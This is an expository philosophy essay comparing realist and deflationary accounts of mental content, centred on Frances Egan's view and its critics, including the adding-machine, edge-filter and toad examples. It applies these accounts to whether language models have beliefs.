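# Deflationary and realist accounts of mental content, and what they imply about belief in AI systems

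## Belief, content and what the dispute is about

To believe something is to take it to be true. Few people doubt that adult humans have beliefs, and most assume that dogs and apes do too. Philosophers of mind disagree about what has to go on inside a creature, or a machine, for it to have a belief. Realists hold that a belief involves an inner state with a definite meaning, which the state would have even if nobody interpreted it. Deflationists hold that belief, or inner representation, requires less. Some of them treat the meaning of an inner state as a description that scientists add to a causal story because it is useful. Others treat belief as a pattern in what a creature does and is ready to do, however it works inside. Philosophers had argued about this for decades in the case of people and animals before language models arrived. The models have sharpened the dispute because they answer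 questions much as a believer would, and researchers can inspect and alter their internal workings.

### One ordinary belief

Maria believes that the library closes at six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have whenever they regard something as true. They need not be thinking about it at the time, so Maria still has her belief about the library while she sleeps. Her belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses. "The library closes at six" and its German translation express the same proposition. Maria could also hope or doubt that the library closes at six, so philosophers group belief with hope and doubt as "propositional attitudes".

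The content of Maria's belief that the library closes at six is what the belief is about, or what it presents as being the case. In English, it follows the word "that". Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. On one view they are sets of possible worlds, and on another they are structures built out of individuals and properties. *Content, Mental*, an encyclopedia article, notes that on all the main accounts a proposition determines truth conditions. The broader term "correctness conditions" refers to how the world must be for a state to be true or accurate. Maria's belief is correct if the library closes at six and incorrect if it closes at five.

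Any account of what connects a state to its subject matter has to explain how the state can be wrong, and this is hard to do. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, illustrates the difficulty with a toy theory, which nobody holds, that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a wall looks red to someone. A red wall in ordinary light can cause that state, and so can a white wall under a hidden red bulb. On the toy theory, the state then means "red wall, or white wall under a red bulb", which is true in both cases. But the person looking at the white wall has plainly made a mistake.

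The vehicle is the physical thing that carries a content. If some pattern of connections between Maria's neurons stores the closing time, that pattern is the vehicle. On a printed timetable, the vehicle is the ink. Unlike a content, a vehicle has a location. Vehicles also cause things to happen, but whether contents do is disputed. Martínez points out that the word also has a cautious use, which lets scientists identify a candidate vehicle and study what it does before they decide what content it carries, or whether it carries any.

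### Representing and believing

What makes an inner state a representation is a different question from what makes a creature or system a believer, though the two are easy to confuse.

Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tied representation to biological function, gave an example of representation without belief. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north slopes downward, so a bacterium that follows its magnet swims away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would poison it. On Dretske's account, a subsystem represents that something is so if it is in a certain state and its function is to enter that state only when that thing is so. The magnet meets this condition, but it can also go wrong. If the bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere, the same magnet drives it up towards the oxygen. Dretske still denied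 that bacteria have beliefs, because he thought a believer needs an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide what it does.

Belief may also be present without a matching stored representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. His neighbours would naturally credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines and field goals, even if they knew nothing about what was in his head. Even in humans, beliefs outnumber stored records. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on indefinitely, and nobody supposes that the brain keeps a separate record for each.

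Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat representation and belief in AI as separate questions. They argue that language models have robust inner representations by the standards of every leading theory that explains representation in physical terms. They consider the evidence for belief inconclusive, because belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably. Finding a pattern inside a network that tracks a fact is therefore not enough to show that the network believes that fact.

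### What belief might require

Philosophers have proposed many conditions on belief. Six matter most to the dispute, and they are listed here roughly from least to most demanding.

1. The system shows a stable pattern of behaviour. Maria sets out by five, tells a friend to hurry, and stares when she finds the windows dark at half past. The pattern depends on what she wants as well as on what she believes, since someone with no interest in books would do none of this. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a test of this kind to AI, asking whether a single underlying belief state would allow an observer to predict a model's various outputs. Its conclusion is that attributing beliefs to the models can be a useful abstraction, and it grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

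2. An inner state guides the behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, break this into two parts: the state must reliably carry information about something, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state would alter the behaviour in an intelligible way. Tree rings show why the use matters. They carry information about the tree's age, but as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads them.

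3. The system can run an inner model of a situation apart from current input. Planning her errands the night before, Maria works out that if she goes to the bank first she will find the library shut. Millière and Buckner contrast this with a static map that only steers the next response. The usual name for the capacity is simulation, which is a different thing from a chatbot's imitation of a speaker, or role-play.

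4. The system draws inferences. Maria believes that the library closes at six, sees that it is half past six, and concludes that it is shut. An inference is a step from some states to others that tends to preserve truth because of what the states represent or how they are structured. Mere association works differently. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "curiosity killed the" has learned a link between particular words, and the link is no help with any other sentence.

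5. The states have structured content, built from reusable parts. If Maria can think that the library closes before the bank, she can also think that the bank closes before the library. That would be no surprise if both thoughts used the same pieces in a different arrangement. The alternative is easy to describe, however odd it sounds: a creature might have one state for "it is raining" and another for "it is raining and cold" with nothing in common between the two except the weather they indicate. Jerry Fodor inferred from facts like Maria's that people think in an inner language. Other philosophers point out that maps have reusable parts as well.

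6. The states have strong content: it is determinate, it belongs to the state itself, and it does not depend on the interests of whoever attributes it. Suppose the library always closes at the moment the guard turns his key. If Maria's belief has strong content, there is a fact about whether it concerns the closing time or the turning of the key, and an interpreter who picks the wrong one has made a mistake. Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, attributes an even stronger version to the "received view" in cognitive science, on which a state has its content essentially (change the content and it becomes a different type of state) and some privileged natural relation fixes what that content is.

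The order is only rough. A street map has structured content but draws no inferences, and the bacterium has an inner state that guides it, though its behaviour shows little pattern.

The list contains two disagreements, one of which is about where belief begins. If a pattern of behaviour is enough, believers may be very common. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is sufficient for being one, from a version that adds background conditions. One motive for adding them is that some pure versions risk implying that thermometers have beliefs. The paper concludes that every viable theory based on interpretation or on behavioural and cognitive dispositions attributes beliefs to language agents, which are AI systems that act by way of a language model. A philosopher who thinks belief requires structured or strong content can withhold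 judgement about these agents. Dretske thought the exact starting point was merely a matter of terminology.

The other disagreement is harder to dismiss as terminology, because it concerns which items on the list are facts about the system. Deflationists about content can accept that the brain has mechanisms that steer behaviour, run in advance of events and pass from one state to another. They deny that strong content is a further fact about those mechanisms. Realists can reply that the items in the middle of the list already use the idea of content. A model is a model of something, and an inference tends to preserve truth, which only states with content can have. So a deflationist who wants to keep simulation and inference has to redescribe them in causal terms or say that the talk of truth comes from the theorist, and either way has to explain why that talk works so well.

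### The main positions

"Realist" and "deflationary" each have more than one meaning in this literature. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, call anyone a realist who thinks that our appeals to belief are legitimate, including philosophers who identify belief with patterns of dispositions. In the dispute about content, a realist holds the narrower view that representations with strong content exist and help to explain behaviour. Millière and Buckner use "deflationary" for the claim that language models succeed by memorisation and shallow pattern matching. That claim is about how competent the models are, and someone could think them extremely competent and still be a deflationist about their content.

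Fodor is the best-known realist. Egan is the leading deflationist about content, and in her *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* she calls content a gloss, an informal description that theorists add to a causal account for some purpose. Eric Schwitzgebel and Daniel Dennett deflate belief instead. Fictionalists treat talk of beliefs as a kind of storytelling that can be useful without being literally true. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) takes such a view of chatbots but does not extend it to human belief.

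| Position | Holder | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Fodor | To believe something is to have an inner representation with that content, which plays the right role in reasoning and action |
| Deflationism about content | Egan | Inner states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss that serves some purpose |
| Dispositionalism about belief | Schwitzgebel | To believe something is to be disposed to act, react and reason as believers of it do |
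| Interpretationism about belief | Dennett | A system has a belief if attributing the belief captures a real pattern in its behaviour |
| Fictionalism about chatbots | Mallory | Treating a chatbot as a speaker is a form of make-believe |

Egan's view concerns content and Dennett's concerns belief, so a philosopher could hold both. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, postpones the argument by crediting the models with quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief when its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes.

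### Three animals and a language model

A desert ant wanders a long way in search of food, and when it finds some it runs almost straight back to its nest. If an experimenter picks it up at the food and sets it down elsewhere, it runs the course that would have led home from the food. Something in the ant keeps track of the direction and distance to the nest, and can get them wrong.

When a rat in a maze stops at a fork and turns its head one way and then the other, cells in its hippocampus (a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation) can fire in the same order as they would if it were running down one of the paths ahead.

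An experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shows an ape that one is empty. The ape reaches for the other cup. It may have reasoned that the food must be there, or it may only have learned to avoid empty cups.

When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, a language model answers "Paris". A person who gave that answer would normally believe it. The model's answer might come from a tendency to follow certain words with others, or from a state that the model also uses to answer which river runs past the tower.

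A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple computing units, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so that the list for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. A program then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights are the numbers on the connections between units. Training adjusts them little by little so that the network predicts its training text better, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The activations are the units' values while the network processes a particular text, and they change with every text. To make a chatbot, developers train the network further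 on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the "redescription fallacy", inferring from the original training task that a model only predicts tokens.

Philosophers distinguish standing beliefs from occurrent ones. Maria has a standing belief about the library while she is cooking, and the same belief becomes occurrent when she glances at the clock and thinks of it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a parallel in language models, where the weights would hold the standing representation that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the activations would carry the occurrent one while the model answers a question about it.

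## Content as a theorist's description

When a neuroscientist says that a brain cell represents an edge, a realist takes the remark literally. Frances Egan takes it to be a gloss on a causal account. She wants to keep the vocabulary of representation in science but give up strong content. She develops this view in two papers (2014, 2020) and in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

Egan sums up the book in three claims. First, treating an inner state as a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, content is not essential to a state, so the same kind of state might have had a different content, or none. Third, people always attribute content for a purpose, which is to characterise features of the mind that are not in themselves about anything.

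The claim about relations goes against the work of Fodor, Dretske and others, who looked for a natural relation that fixes a state's content and can be described without using the idea of meaning. Egan thinks nobody has found one and that scientists manage well enough without it. She accepts that inner states stand in relations to the world, as when a cell fires in response to edges.

### A machine that adds

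In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), Egan describes her simplest example, an adding machine, with two mappings, one from physical states to vehicles and one from vehicles to numbers. Suppose the machine is a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, and the output voltage is the sum of the input voltages. Its builder has used 0.2 volts for each unit.

The realization function, written f_R, sorts physical states into vehicles. No wire stays at exactly 0.4 volts, so the function groups nearby readings. Any reading from 0.35 to 0.45 volts counts as the vehicle s1, 0.55 to 0.65 as s2, and 0.95 to 1.05 as s3. The grouping leaves out properties of the wires that don't matter to the adding, such as their colour and most of their small fluctuations.

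The interpretation function, f_I, takes vehicles to numbers. It assigns 2 to s1, 3 to s2 and 5 to s3.

Now put 0.41 volts on one input wire and 0.58 on the other. The output wire goes to 0.99 volts. Under the two mappings the inputs are 2 and 3, the output is 5, and 2 + 3 = 5. If p1 and p2 are the physical states of the inputs, and together they cause the output state p3, then

f_I(f_R(p3)) = f_I(f_R(p1)) + f_I(f_R(p2)).

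The machine computes addition if the equation holds over a sufficient range of inputs, not just in one case, which could be a coincidence. For example, 0.2 and 0.8 volts, which map to 1 and 4, must also produce a voltage that maps to 5.

The voltages alone cause the machine's behavior. Fodor would have agreed, since his "formality condition" is that computational processes respond only to the non-semantic properties of symbols. He and Egan disagree about whether the content of an inner state belongs in the scientific account of what that state is.

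For Egan, s1, s2 and s3 are representational vehicles because an interpretation assigns contents to them. Without an interpretation they would be "mere causal relays", a phrase she takes from the philosopher William Ramsey, but they would behave just as they do now, since their causal roles do not depend on anyone's interpretation. On her account, a vehicle also need not resemble a word or a sentence. A pattern of activation inside a neural network qualifies if a theorist shows that it contributes causally to some capacity and assigns it a content.

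### A filter that finds edges

Egan calls the numbers in the adding machine mathematical contents. She gives a lower status to contents about things in the world, such as edges, flies and closing times, which she calls cognitive contents. Her main example is the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of early vision, published in 1982.

Marr described a filter that takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image, smooths out the noise and picks out the places where the brightness changes sharply. Mathematically, it computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, ∇²(G * I), where I is the intensity at each point, G is a bell-shaped weighting, * means averaging each point with its neighbours using that weighting, and ∇² adds the second derivatives along the image's two axes.

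A simple example leaves out the smoothing and uses a single row of intensities: 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Adding each point's two neighbours and subtracting twice the point itself gives 0, 40, −40 and 0 for the four middle points. The switch from positive to negative, which Marr called a zero-crossing, falls exactly where the dark stretch meets the bright one.

That calculation can be described without referring to edges, or even light. Egan pointed out in 2014 that the same filter would compute the same function in an auditory system or a brain in a vat. Mathematical content is essential to this way of describing the filter, but only because saying that a mechanism computes a function means treating its inputs and outputs as standing for the function's arguments and values.

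Whether the calculation helps an animal see depends on the environment. In ours, sharp changes of intensity that appear at several scales at once usually come from something physical, such as the boundary of an object or a change in lighting. Egan calls such facts the ecological component of the theory. She includes them in what she calls the theory proper, along with the function, the algorithm that computes it, and the structures and processes involved. She argues that the theory proper is enough to explain how the filter helps an animal see what is where, and why it sometimes fails.

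The gloss introduces the word "edge." Marr labelled one of the structures in his theory EDGE, and a scientist who says that it represents an edge connects the mathematics to the ability that needed explaining. The gloss also lets scientists classify each run of the filter as accurate or mistaken. In dim light, a shadow may trigger EDGE. The filter has done the same calculation as always, and has made a mistake only relative to the task of seeing what is where. Glosses also help students keep track of a complicated system, and early in a research project they can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

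Egan supports the claim that content is not essential with a story about a textbook. A visual mechanism on Earth, Visua, has states that correlate with edges. Its physical duplicate on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, has states that correlate with shadows, and this helps the creatures there to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth drop because readers now need an appendix explaining how people see edges. On Egan's telling, "edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge" but less useful to people on Earth.

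The story works only if the two mechanisms are in the same kind of state, and a realist doesn't have to accept that they are. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, says that Egan comes close to assuming what she has to show, since the same aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on where it is and what it measures. Orlandi adds that a state may have a genuine meaning in one system even if it could have meant something else in another. That seems right. The textbook story counts against the idea that states have their contents essentially, which is only one part of what realists have defended.

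### Beliefs and temperatures

Egan extends the account to everyday belief by comparing belief attribution to measurement. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we pick out a physical magnitude by its place on a numerical scale. Only some relations between the numbers carry over to the temperatures. For example, 20 is twice 10, but a room at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C.

On Egan's view, "Maria believes that the library closes at six" works in the same way. The that-clause picks out what Egan calls a causal complex, some state of Maria that, given what she wants, gets her out of the house by five. The words in the clause have a certain order, but this does not imply that the state has parts in a certain order, just as describing the air in a room with a numeral does not imply that the air contains a numeral. Scientists have to find out whether the state shares any of the clause's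 structure.

On this view, people who talk about beliefs take no position on how the brain realises them, so they are not committed to Fodor's inner sentences. Egan says in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that the logical relations among the sentences used to specify beliefs model the causal processes behind behaviour. For example, "the library closes at six" and "it is half past six" together entail that the library is shut, and a person who believes both will probably not set off for it. Egan thinks the practice also shapes the people it describes, because they hold one another to standards of rationality, which makes them easier to predict.

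Egan uses the comparison to address an old puzzle. Oscar lives on Earth, and his physically identical twin lives on a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical make-up. Many philosophers hold that the two have thoughts with different contents, one about water and the other about "twater". Others feel that the two must be psychologically alike. Egan accepts both points, since two contents can pick out the same inner state just as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that 212°F and 100°C denote a single property, whereas "water" and "twater" refer to different substances. Egan can reply that a belief report mentions the liquid only as a means of picking out Oscar's inner state. The reviewer also asks what sorts beliefs into types if content does not, and this is harder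 for her to answer. For a computational mechanism she can point to the structures and the function they compute, but everyday psychology offers nothing so definite.

Orlandi raises further problems with the analogy. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary, but the choice between two beliefs to attribute to someone seems much less so, and it is unclear what would count as changing scales. The that-clause also does not distinguish a belief that it is raining from a hope that it is raining. Egan can answer the point about hope fairly easily by appealing to the causal role of the inner state, since Fodor too uses its role to separate belief from hope. The point about scales is more serious. A simple formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and physicists can explain which features of the numbers are meaningful. Until someone supplies a similar rule for that-clauses, the comparison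 is promising but not yet a theory of belief reports.

### What Egan keeps and what she drops

Egan accepts that there are inner vehicles, which she thinks are as real as genes. She also accepts the computations, each vehicle's causal role in them, and the correlations between vehicles and the environment. She rejects the idea that a vehicle has its cognitive content independently of anyone's explanatory purposes, and she gives up the search for a natural relation that would fix that content. She also rejects the assumption that a science of the mind must explain meaning before its explanations are legitimate.

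Egan's view is quite different from fictionalism because, as she points out, fictional objects cannot cause anything, whereas vehicles do. It also differs from Dennett's view, since her vehicles have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them.

Noam Chomsky argued that "representation" in a theory like Marr's refers only to an inner structure, not to anything the structure is about, and that talk of content is just informal motivation for the theory. Egan agrees that the talk is informal but thinks Chomsky underrates it. She argues that scientists set out to explain seeing, grasping and understanding speech, all of which can succeed or fail, and that a purely mathematical theory leaves open whether it has explained any of them. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, objected from the opposite direction. He accepted the distinction between mathematical and cognitive content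 but refused to treat cognitive content as a gloss. Egan answered that a theory has to "double back" at some point to the commonsense questions that prompted it, and that it does so through representational content.

A reader of Egan's online summary objected that if research starts from a capacity described in terms of meaning, then meaning is in the theory from the beginning. Egan replied that the target is indeed described intentionally, that is, as being about things, but that it "doesn't follow that the explanation given by the theory is intentional". She had already compared the case with biology. People wanted to know what made living things alive, and biochemists explained it with molecules, none of which contains a vital spark. Egan's distinction is sound, because an explanation does not have to use the vocabulary of the question. But it leaves open whether the non-intentional explanation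 of a given capacity is complete, which biochemists had to show for one process at a time.

### Finding the vehicles

Egan's position requires vehicles to be real even though their contents are glosses. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that she cannot have both. A brain is full of signals, and nothing marks some of them as the vehicles. Experimenters start with a variable, such as the onset of a cue or a feature of a stimulus, and look for neural activity that varies with it. They provisionally take the activity to represent the variable, guess at a computation, and then revise all of these together. They may begin by counting how often one cell fires and later conclude that the timing matters, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies say that if content guides every step, moving it outside the theory is only a verbal manoeuvre.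 They suspect that Egan's view will become either pragmatism about vehicles as well or realism about content.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan distinguishes the experimental variable from the content. A cell's firing when a cue appears is a causal fact that belongs in the theory proper. This fact helps determine which content a scientist will assign, but it is not itself a content. Egan also accepts, as she did in the book, that a provisional content can help scientists discover a vehicle, but she denies that this makes the content part of what the vehicle is.

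Egan's reply refutes the claim that vehicle hunting is impossible without content, since an experimenter could in principle report every step as a correlation. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might be purely causal, but they think it is a mistake to judge the science only by that result. Their point is a problem for Egan because she also offers her account as an accurate description of how cognitive scientists work. If "the theory" includes the working hypotheses that researchers test, then content is part of it much of the time.

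Oron Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that what a gate's voltages represent settles which function it computes. His example is an electronic gate whose output is low when both inputs are low, and high otherwise. It computes OR if high voltage is read as true, and AND if low voltage is. Shagrir imagines the gate connecting two pressure sensors to a mechanical arm. In one set-up, pressure on a sensor produces a high voltage, and pressure on either sensor moves the arm. In another, pressure produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sensors. The gate is the same in both, but OR explains the first arm's movements and AND explains the second's. If Shagrir is right and content is a theorist's gloss, then computation is a gloss too.

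Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, denies that anything here is semantic. The voltages that reach the gate and the way it responds to them completely explain the arm's behaviour, and these facts are causal. She is surely right about the arm's behaviour, but it is less clear whether the causal facts also make OR the one correct description, because someone who swapped the labels on the voltages would predict all the same movements.

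### Whether anything literally computes

Michael Kirchhoff, in *The Idealized Mind* (2025), argues against taking the mathematics as a literal description of the brain. The Laplacian of a Gaussian applies to smooth, noise-free input over an infinite domain, and neurons receive no such input. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he compares the formula to the ideal gas law, which treats the forces between molecules as zero. Physicists use the law without believing that real molecules exert no forces, and he argues that neuroscientists can likewise use the formula without believing that the brain computes it. In his view, Egan has mistaken a feature of the model for a feature of the brain.

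In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan accepts that the model is idealised but says it can still be approximately true. All physical systems are noisy, so if noise prevents brains from literally computing, it prevents laptops too, and there are no physical computers.

Egan and Kirchhoff continued their exchange in the comments, discussing a calculator that adds 53 and 47. Kirchhoff thought it unclear whether a device that computes only under an interpretation really computes. Egan asked what more computing could require than a causal organisation that one can interpret in this way: "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world." Kirchhoff answered that it must also be true that the device computes the function. He denied that his argument about brains depends on what one says about laptops. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff says that a computer cannot compute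 the Laplacian of a Gaussian "in the mathematical sense".

Egan has the stronger argument about idealisation. The adding circuit described earlier gave 0.99 volts where perfect arithmetic required 1.00, but it would be odd to conclude that it failed to add. Kirchhoff's worry about interpretation is harder to answer, because the same physical states can be interpreted in many ways. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, takes an adder whose inputs run from 1 to 9 and reads its states as presidents of the United States. Jackson was the seventh, Harrison the ninth and Lincoln the sixteenth, so a machine that computes 7 + 9 = 16 also computes a function that takes Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. Egan can leave the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" to the gloss, but she puts mathematical content inside the theory proper, and Facchin argues that she cannot set aside indeterminacy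 there.

In the book, as Shagrir reports, Egan dismisses such deviant readings because they explain nothing. Mathematical content is meant to characterise the causal organisation behind a capacity. She has also said there is little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector. Orlandi wonders whether "content" is then the right word, and it may not be. But Egan could give up the word without losing much. The presidents and the numbers share a structure over that range, so both readings describe the same causal organisation, which is what she needs to be real.

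### Why the descriptions work

Orlandi's main challenge is to explain why describing states in terms of content succeeds. Treating the filter's states as representing intensities and edges predicts what the filter will do, and "she believes it is raining" picks out the state that leads someone to take an umbrella rather than one that makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist can simply answer that the states really do have those contents.

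Egan replies in the 2020 paper that the realist reverses the order of explanation. Scientists choose a content because it captures a salient part of the causal network around a state, so it is unsurprising that the content seems to explain what the state does. The ecological component of the theory describes how EDGE occurs when edges are present and how the rest of the visual system uses it in ways that suit edges. Saying that EDGE represents an edge summarizes these two facts.

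Ramsey (2021) argues in *Defending Representation Realism* that deflationary accounts are unstable because they either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no representations. He had earlier required that a theory of representation not explain representation away. Egan rejects this requirement. She says that any successful reduction can seem to leave out what it was meant to explain, and that if scientists explain representation in more basic terms, the word "representation" will have to drop out of the explanation at some point.

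Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, instead accepts Egan's standards and tries to meet them. He reads her as holding that content is explanatory only if scientists use it to sort states into types and a natural relation fixes it. He argues that the content attributed in a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets both conditions. On his reading, a change in what the states represented would change how well the system recognised faces, or how it did so, and the contents depend on which differences the system itself can detect and decode. If he is right about this case, attributing content does not always depend on a theorist's purposes.

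Egan could reply that detecting and decoding are causal processes, which she already includes in the theory proper, and that calling the result a representation of a face adds only the gloss. Heemskerk would say that those processes fix the content. They could agree on every measurement in the face study and still disagree about this. In her reply to Mace and Roskies, Egan says that she differs from a thoroughgoing realist over whether objective facts of this kind fully determine what a state is about, or whether someone's explanatory goals are always needed as well. She thinks the facts always leave several contents possible. Orlandi answers that not knowing exactly what a toad's neurons represent is no reason to think that they represent nothing.

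## Whether anything fixes a single content

A toad sits still until something small and dark moves past, and then it shoots out its tongue. Around its pond the thing is nearly always a fly. Certain cells in the toad's visual system fire just before the snap, and philosophers have argued for decades about what their firing represents. The usual candidates are "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing". (Some of them write about frogs, which makes no difference to the argument.)

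Egan thinks each reading is defensible for some purpose. As Orlandi reports her view, a biologist who wants to know how the toad's visual system evolved would do best with "nutritious flying object", while one who wants to know how it works today would choose "moving wormlike stimulus", which is closer to what the cells respond to. Egan thinks neither biologist is wrong about the toad, and this indeterminacy is her main reason for treating content about the outside world as a gloss.

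### The argument from the toad

The argument has five steps.

1. Around the pond, the state occurs when a fly is present, when food is present and when a small dark moving thing is present, because these are nearly always the same object.
2. Every natural fact about the state fits all three readings. This includes what causes it, what it correlates with, what it makes the toad do and why toads evolved to have it.
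3. If the state had strong content, some natural fact would make one reading right and the others wrong.
4. So the state does not have strong content.
5. Scientists do choose between the readings, and often for good reasons. Since the natural facts don't settle the choice, the reasons must come from what the scientists want to explain.

The toad's state is accurate in different situations under the three readings. Suppose an experimenter pulls a black pellet past the toad on a thread, and the toad snaps at it. The state is accurate if it means "small dark moving thing" but mistaken if it means "fly" or "food".

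Realists can dispute step 2 by finding a natural fact that favours one reading. They can also accept step 4, since strong content is determinate by definition, and dispute step 5 instead. On the second approach, the toad's state has a somewhat imprecise content, and has it regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

### Information and causes

One long tradition starts from the idea that a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein give Dretske's strict definition: a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability of p.

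Both definitions have problems, which an invented example shows. Suppose the toad's cells fire 100 times in a summer, always at something small, dark and moving, which is a fly 95 times and a drifting seed 5 times. On the strict definition, the firing carries the information that something small, dark and moving is present, since the probability of that given the firing is 1, but not that a fly is present, since the probability of that is only 0.95. This picks out one reading, but a state that occurs only when its content is true can never be wrong. On the looser definition, the firing also carries information about flies, since 0.95 is far above the chance of finding a fly in front of a toad at a random moment, but it carries information about food, seeds and warm weather too, so the definition doesn't pick out one reading.

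Dretske tried to allow for error by appealing to a learning period. On his account, a state represents whatever it carried information about when the animal finished learning, and it is in error if it later occurs when that thing is absent. But it is hard to say when learning finishes, and a seed drifting past during the learning period would also have set off the cells. If toads snap by instinct, they have no learning period.

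Causal theories face the disjunction problem, which the red wall illustrated. In Millière and Buckner's version, flies usually cause a frog's state and bees occasionally do, so the state means "fly or bee" and snapping at a bee is not a mistake. The philosopher Dennis Stampe responded by counting only what would cause the state under optimal conditions, meaning those in which the animal's mechanisms work normally. But a toad with perfect eyesight in good light will still snap at a pellet.

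Fodor gave a more ingenious answer, which he called asymmetric dependence. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do mules painted to look like zebras. The mules do so only because zebras do, whereas zebras would cause the thought even if nobody had ever painted a mule. Fodor held that a concept refers to the thing whose causal link to it the other links depend on. This works well for the mule. In the toad's case, however, the pellet's power to set off the cells does not depend on the fly's. Both depend on the cells responding to small dark moving things, so by Fodor's test the content seems to be "small dark moving thing". If so, a toad that swallows a pellet has not misperceived it.

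### Maps and their subjects

Structural theories explain what a system's states represent by how those states are related to one another. A map represents a town because the distances between its marks mirror the distances between places. A toad has to aim its tongue, so its visual system must have different states for different directions. If neighbouring directions have neighbouring states, these relations can explain why the states represent where the prey is. They are much less help in determining whether the states represent it as a fly or a pellet.

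The bigger problem is that one structure can match many things. The same arrangement of marks could be a map of two towns with the same layout, or a diagram of something that isn't a town at all. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, proposes specifying what is being compared before looking for a match, by asking which features of the structure affect the system that uses it. Structure then lets a creature work out facts about the world that it isn't currently sensing, which simple correlation cannot do. But the account now depends partly on how the system uses the structure.

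### What the state is for

Teleological theories, or teleosemantics, explain a state's content by its biological function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood explains why natural selection kept hearts, and a heart that stops still has this function. A state can likewise fail to perform its function, as the magnet in Dretske's bacterium does in the wrong hemisphere, so these theories allow for error, which purely informational and causal theories struggled to explain.

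Evolutionary history does not yet settle what the toad's perceptual state represents. Karen Neander looks at how the state is produced. On her account, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, toads evolved cells with the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects, because toads with such cells caught more flies. The cells therefore represent small, dark, moving objects. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the mechanisms that use the state. The toad's tongue and gut perform the functions they were selected for only if the thing in front of it is food, so the content is "food". Toads prospered both because their cells fired at small, dark things and because those things were edible. Neander and Millikan can agree on every detail of this history and still assign different contents, so step 2 of the indeterminacy argument still looks plausible.

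Shea (2018) makes the most developed attempt to block it, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. He combines functions with the correlations and structural correspondences that a system exploits. The functions are outcomes that the system produces reliably and that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. A state's content is the correlated condition that directly helps to explain how the system came to produce the stabilised outcome.

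In Shea's example, a rat is at location L in a maze, a cell in its brain is firing, and it sets off along an efficient route to some food. It has found food from this spot before, and the reward reinforced both the route and the processing behind it. The firing correlates with being at L and also with being near a black dot on the floor, because there happens to be one at L. Being at L is part of the cause of the rat's success, since its route leads to the food from there. The dot contributed nothing, and someone could use it to explain the success only by adding that it shows where L is. So the cell represents location L.

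Egan, reviewing Shea's book, objected that preferring the direct explanation itself reflects the theorist's interests. Shea replies in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies* with the example of a frog catching a fly. The frog shoots out its tongue and swallows the fly, and the habit survives because frogs that feed survive. The fly's black color plays no part in keeping the frog alive. Volume often goes with mass, but a set of scales tips because of mass, regardless of who is looking at it. Similarly, the causes of the frog's survival do not depend on the theorist's interests, and they rule out "small dark thing" as the content.

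Shea concedes that he is unsure whether the relevant cause is the biological category "fly" or the ecological category "flying nutritious object". He also concedes that the frog in philosophers' examples is simpler than a real frog. Real animals usually use an early visual signal for several purposes, which favours "little black thing" as its content. A toad's visual system has many stages, so Neander could be right about an early stage and Shea about a later one.

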